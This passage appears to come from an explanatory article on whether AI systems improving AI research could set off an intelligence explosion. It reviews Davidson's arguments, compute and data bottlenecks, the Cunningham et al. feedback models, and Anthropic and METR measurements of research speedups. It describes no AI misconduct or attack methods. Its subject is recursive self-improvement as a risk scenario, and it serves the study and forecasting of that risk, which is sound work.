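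Davidson argues that progress would still accelerate, because these two handicaps slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each still takes less time than the one before. He would be surprised if the two handicaps together made the explosion more than twice as long.

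This reasoning fails if the handicap grows. In the example, each improvement takes three-quarters as long as the last, so a handicap that lengthened each step by a further third would cancel the acceleration. Davidson has a reason to expect that the handicap won't grow, since the paradigm tax no longer applies to a model that has learned to master unfamiliar ideas. He also notes that data in many fields is already close to the level of human experts, and the effect may be small if progress there hasn't slowed. But no AI has yet moved far enough beyond human research to test either point.

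### Compute for experiments

Davidson concedes that a shortage of compute could stop the acceleration. Some algorithms, such as the transformer, help more when developers train with more compute. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips grows slowly by definition. He thinks an explosion might well never start if past algorithms would have improved only half as fast without growing compute.

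Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the AI's capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays fixed, better algorithms raise C until A reaches T, and C then stops at T². The nine economists don't claim that AI works like this. They also point out that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their compute was growing while they searched. If compute stopped growing, developers might find other kinds.

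Experiments need chips, and already take most of the compute that companies spend on research. If the number of AI researchers doubled but the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have half as many chips. No one knows whether cleverer researchers could manage with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

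AI might also improve only some parts of the training process. If a run has two necessary parts whose costs add up, overall efficiency follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose a process has two parts that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that part's cost to zero, overall efficiency only doubles, so the acceleration is temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are very likely.

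### From checkable tasks to other work

AI learns fastest on tasks whose results a program can check, and much AI research involves such tasks, like making training code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI research can accelerate even if only the narrow ones improve. For example, AI could become far better at optimising code and proving theorems while improving slowly at running a business.

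Davidson replies that a learning method can transfer even when a trained network doesn't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both. In the same way, AI researchers might use digital tasks to find a method that learns from very few examples, then apply it to ordinary jobs. For each job, a thousand people could record their work for four months, which would give AI over 300 years of experience. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

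Such a method doesn't exist yet, and Davidson says it is unclear how much less data language models need now than they used to. His 300 years of recordings also contain nothing that takes longer than four months to unfold, such as whether a manager's strategy worked two years later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of a drug whose effects take decades of use to appear, however intelligent the AI studying it is. Many companies may also refuse to share recordings of their work.

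A lack of data could also delay the point at which AI takes over research. There is plenty of data on people writing code, but little that shows good judgement about which experiments to run. Davidson thinks this might cause a significant delay if skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly.

### Measurements at AI companies

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

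Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups for real training, because they depend on how much the original code leaves to improve. This mattered in a METR experiment using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speedup. According to The Decoder, METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small improvements. METR roughly estimated that people needed 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but take only the low-hanging ones.

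Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses what to try next in research. It took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude models what they would do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model five months earlier, the figure was 51%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

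All of these Anthropic figures are self-reported. In a March 2026 poll, also self-reported, the median respondent among 130 research staff said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, criticised its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

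OpenAI's researchers are also using AI much more. A company chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. The chart does not measure how much faster research went.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an eleven-week review that found Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. In August, Anthropic had said it didn't believe its AI was speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR puts the overall speedup between 1.3 and 3 times and attributes about 80% of it to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and thought that hiring, new data or a single research breakthrough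 couldn't explain why the speedup had lasted.

Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80%. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the estimates.

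Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra wrote the 2020 forecast and now works at METR, but not on this assessment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold: progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. The disagreement may therefore be about whether AI has to cause the whole doubling.

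Individual productivity seems to have grown much more than the overall pace. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would without AI. They may be exaggerating, or the gains may apply to only part of their work. A 12-fold speedup of just over half the work would double the overall pace if the rest took as long as before. Anthropic says that human review of code is already a bottleneck, but METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

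### Whether the feedback is strong enough

If AI makes research twice as fast and then helps no further, progress settles at a higher but steady rate instead of exploding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this case from self-amplifying progress with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Progress amplifies itself only if each improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, after allowing for research getting harder.

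Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether this is happening. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates on its own if the result is more than one:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. The paper assumes that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. From Epoch AI's data on compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it estimates that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, which makes the last quantity 6.5. For the product of the three quantities to exceed 1, each extra ECI point must then raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

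They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assume gave researchers no help. If staff are now four times as productive, as the Anthropic poll suggested, productivity rose by about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that AI progress probably wasn't sustaining its own acceleration over that period. In a July note published by METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

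Small changes to the inputs reverse the result. The table shows the threshold under other figures for algorithmic progress, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Algorithmic progress | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, as in the paper | 1 | 15% |
| 10× a year, Epoch AI's best guess | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3× a year, half of it dependent on growing compute | 0.5 | 31% |

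A gain of 9% exceeds the 7% threshold but is well below the 15% and 31% thresholds. If AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, which is below all three. The thresholds are higher if research effort has grown more than threefold a year. Effort may be growing that fast, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

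The recent gain per point may also be higher than the average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 of those 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but the recent gain would be 17% a point, enough to pass the paper's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing.

In these models, three-month training runs don't prevent AI research from accelerating, as long as developers can use some of their progress to shorten the runs. An explosion that lasts only a few weeks is unlikely, though, unless runs are already much shorter when it begins or most of the gains come from post-training. The models are less useful for predicting whether an explosion will happen at all, because that depends on how much AI helps with research and how much progress depends on new chips, and nobody has measured either well. Companies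 could narrow the range of predictions by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend running agents.
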